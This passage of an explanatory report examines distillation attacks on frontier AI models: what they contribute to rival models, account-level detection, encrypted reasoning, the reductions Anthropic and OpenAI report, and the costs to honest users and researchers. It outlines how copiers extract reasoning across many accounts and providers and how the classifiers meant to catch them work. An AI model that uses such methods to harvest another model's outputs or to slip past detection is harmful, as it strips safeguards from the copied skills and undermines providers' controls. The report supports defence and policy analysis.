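### How much the copies owe to distillation

The volume of data can't settle this, as a rough calculation shows. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the campaigns that Anthropic described in February yielded about 33 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 15 trillion tokens of general text that a large language model may learn from in the first stage of its training. But developers teach skills such as coding and tool use mostly in later stages, with far less data, and 33 billion tokens could be a large share of that data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to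 only 0.3 billion tokens, so they are a weak basis for any claim about the company's models as a whole.

Interconnects calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A company that hasn't built its own training process for a skill can improve massively, and catch up much faster, by distilling data from the best model for it. For other skills it gains less. This seems more plausible than the agencies' view, because the campaigns were uneven, with the three companies asking Claude mainly for help with reasoning, coding and tool use.

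Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It argues that this progress therefore doesn't prove that US controls on chip exports have failed, and that the controls also limit copying, because large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so its estimate is not neutral.

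Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that AI systems increasingly help with AI research, so a company that copies today's capabilities also gets a better starting point for developing the next ones. This would make even a modest contribution from distillation important. He adds that the Chinese military has been seeking to integrate AI, including DeepSeek's models, into its command and intelligence systems.

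The direct test would be to train the same student model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models, and nobody appears to have published an independent estimate. Anthropic's comparison of full reasoning with summaries comes closest, but both students in that comparison learned from Claude.

American companies also argue that distillation is dangerous even if it contributes little to a rival's general progress. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), for example, accuses Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI, of copying leading US models' cybersecurity skills. A copier collects useful answers, not refusals, so the student can learn the skill without the original's safeguards. The student's safety then depends on what its developer adds, and Anthropic says the copiers have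 released such models without matching safeguards.

### Accounts, patterns and shared signals

A provider can make accounts harder to open and ban abusive ones faster. Anthropic strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common routes to a fraudulent account. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. However, in the campaigns Anthropic described in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Bans therefore limit how much data a copier can take from each account, but how easily the copier can open another depends on the identity checks.

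Providers also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic has built classifiers that recognise typical distillation prompts, including requests to write out reasoning, and tools that detect coordinated activity. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with the throughput of a large company. A start-up could match both descriptions on its launch day. These signals therefore have the same base-rate problem as every monitor for copiers, which is that copiers are so rare that most flagged accounts may be legitimate.

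When a copier divides its work among several companies' models, each company sees only part of the copying. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings from the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because other companies' models had the same weakness. Without such cooperation, a company that protects its own model well may only drive copiers to a competitor's.

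### Locking up the reasoning

Both companies now give most users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is the most valuable thing a copier can collect. But a model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning, so the customer's software stores an encrypted copy that only the provider can decrypt and sends it back with each request.

Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* describes two checks on reasoning returned this way, introduced with the model Claude Fable 5.1. The API, the interface through which software sends requests, first checks whether the current model may read the reasoning. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from the slightly older Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5.1's. The API then checks that everything before the reasoning is unchanged, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages.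 If anything has changed, it either rejects the request or drops the reasoning from that point on. The second check applies by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Similarly, if a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also checks whether what its models send to outside software tools contains reasoning. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, lists the training of the models among the company's defences.

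Anthropic adds a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. Like the puzzles of Dziedzic and colleagues, this makes repeated attempts expensive.

### What the reported reductions measure

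On 12 October Anthropic said its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI published its own results in November. The table's figure of six attacking models in OpenAI's tests comes from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief.

| Company | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that copiers extracted, relative to the earlier level | 100% | 1% to 10% |
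| OpenAI | Successful test attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Successful test attacks on reasoning from the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic's number comes from real traffic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, says it counts reasoning tokens. It leaves out final answers and summaries, which a copier can still collect and train on. It also can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to detect, or conversations that copiers bought from third parties, a practice Martindale describes as hard to stop. Anthropic called the evidence early. Some of the measures were only weeks old, so copiers had had little time to adapt.

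A 99% fall in tokens probably reduces what the student learns by less than 99%, because a student tends to learn the most from the first examples of a skill. A copier with plenty of its own data, like the one that imitated the house-number reader, may need very few examples.

In OpenAI's own tests, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a campaign of 16,000 prompts aimed at earlier reasoning would succeed about 8,600 times against the old model and 32 times against the new one. These estimates assume that real copiers attack the way OpenAI's testers did. A benchmark can't include methods its designers haven't thought of, and the July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel.

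### What honest users and researchers lose

In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (June 2026), the programmer McCanna describes looking through the records that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He expected to find the agent's reasoning but found only an encrypted string of 600 characters. He read in the documentation that users get a summary and that access to the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on these records.

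O'Shei objects to the same practice at OpenAI. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens. Written reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who can read it may stop the agent before it does damage. A good summary might include that sign, but the customer has to trust the provider to include it.

Preserved thinking creates extra work for developers. Suppose a coding assistant saves space by deleting a file the user no longer needs from a long conversation. This changes the text that came before the later reasoning, so the API rejects the request or the model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that some developers would have to update their software.

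At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a developer who sends 100,000 honest requests a month could have up to 100 of them blocked, and would still pay for them. A tutoring service that asks for every step of a solution would probably have more requests wrongly blocked than a travel agency, because its requests look more like a distiller's. Anthropic says it also gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

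Researchers who test models may be the most exposed to these defences, because a benchmark sends thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. Khilar's detectors usually flagged a customer who ran such a benchmark from several accounts. The US agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. If a provider did this to a researcher by mistake, the researcher would publish a score for a worse model than other customers use, without the researcher or the readers knowing.
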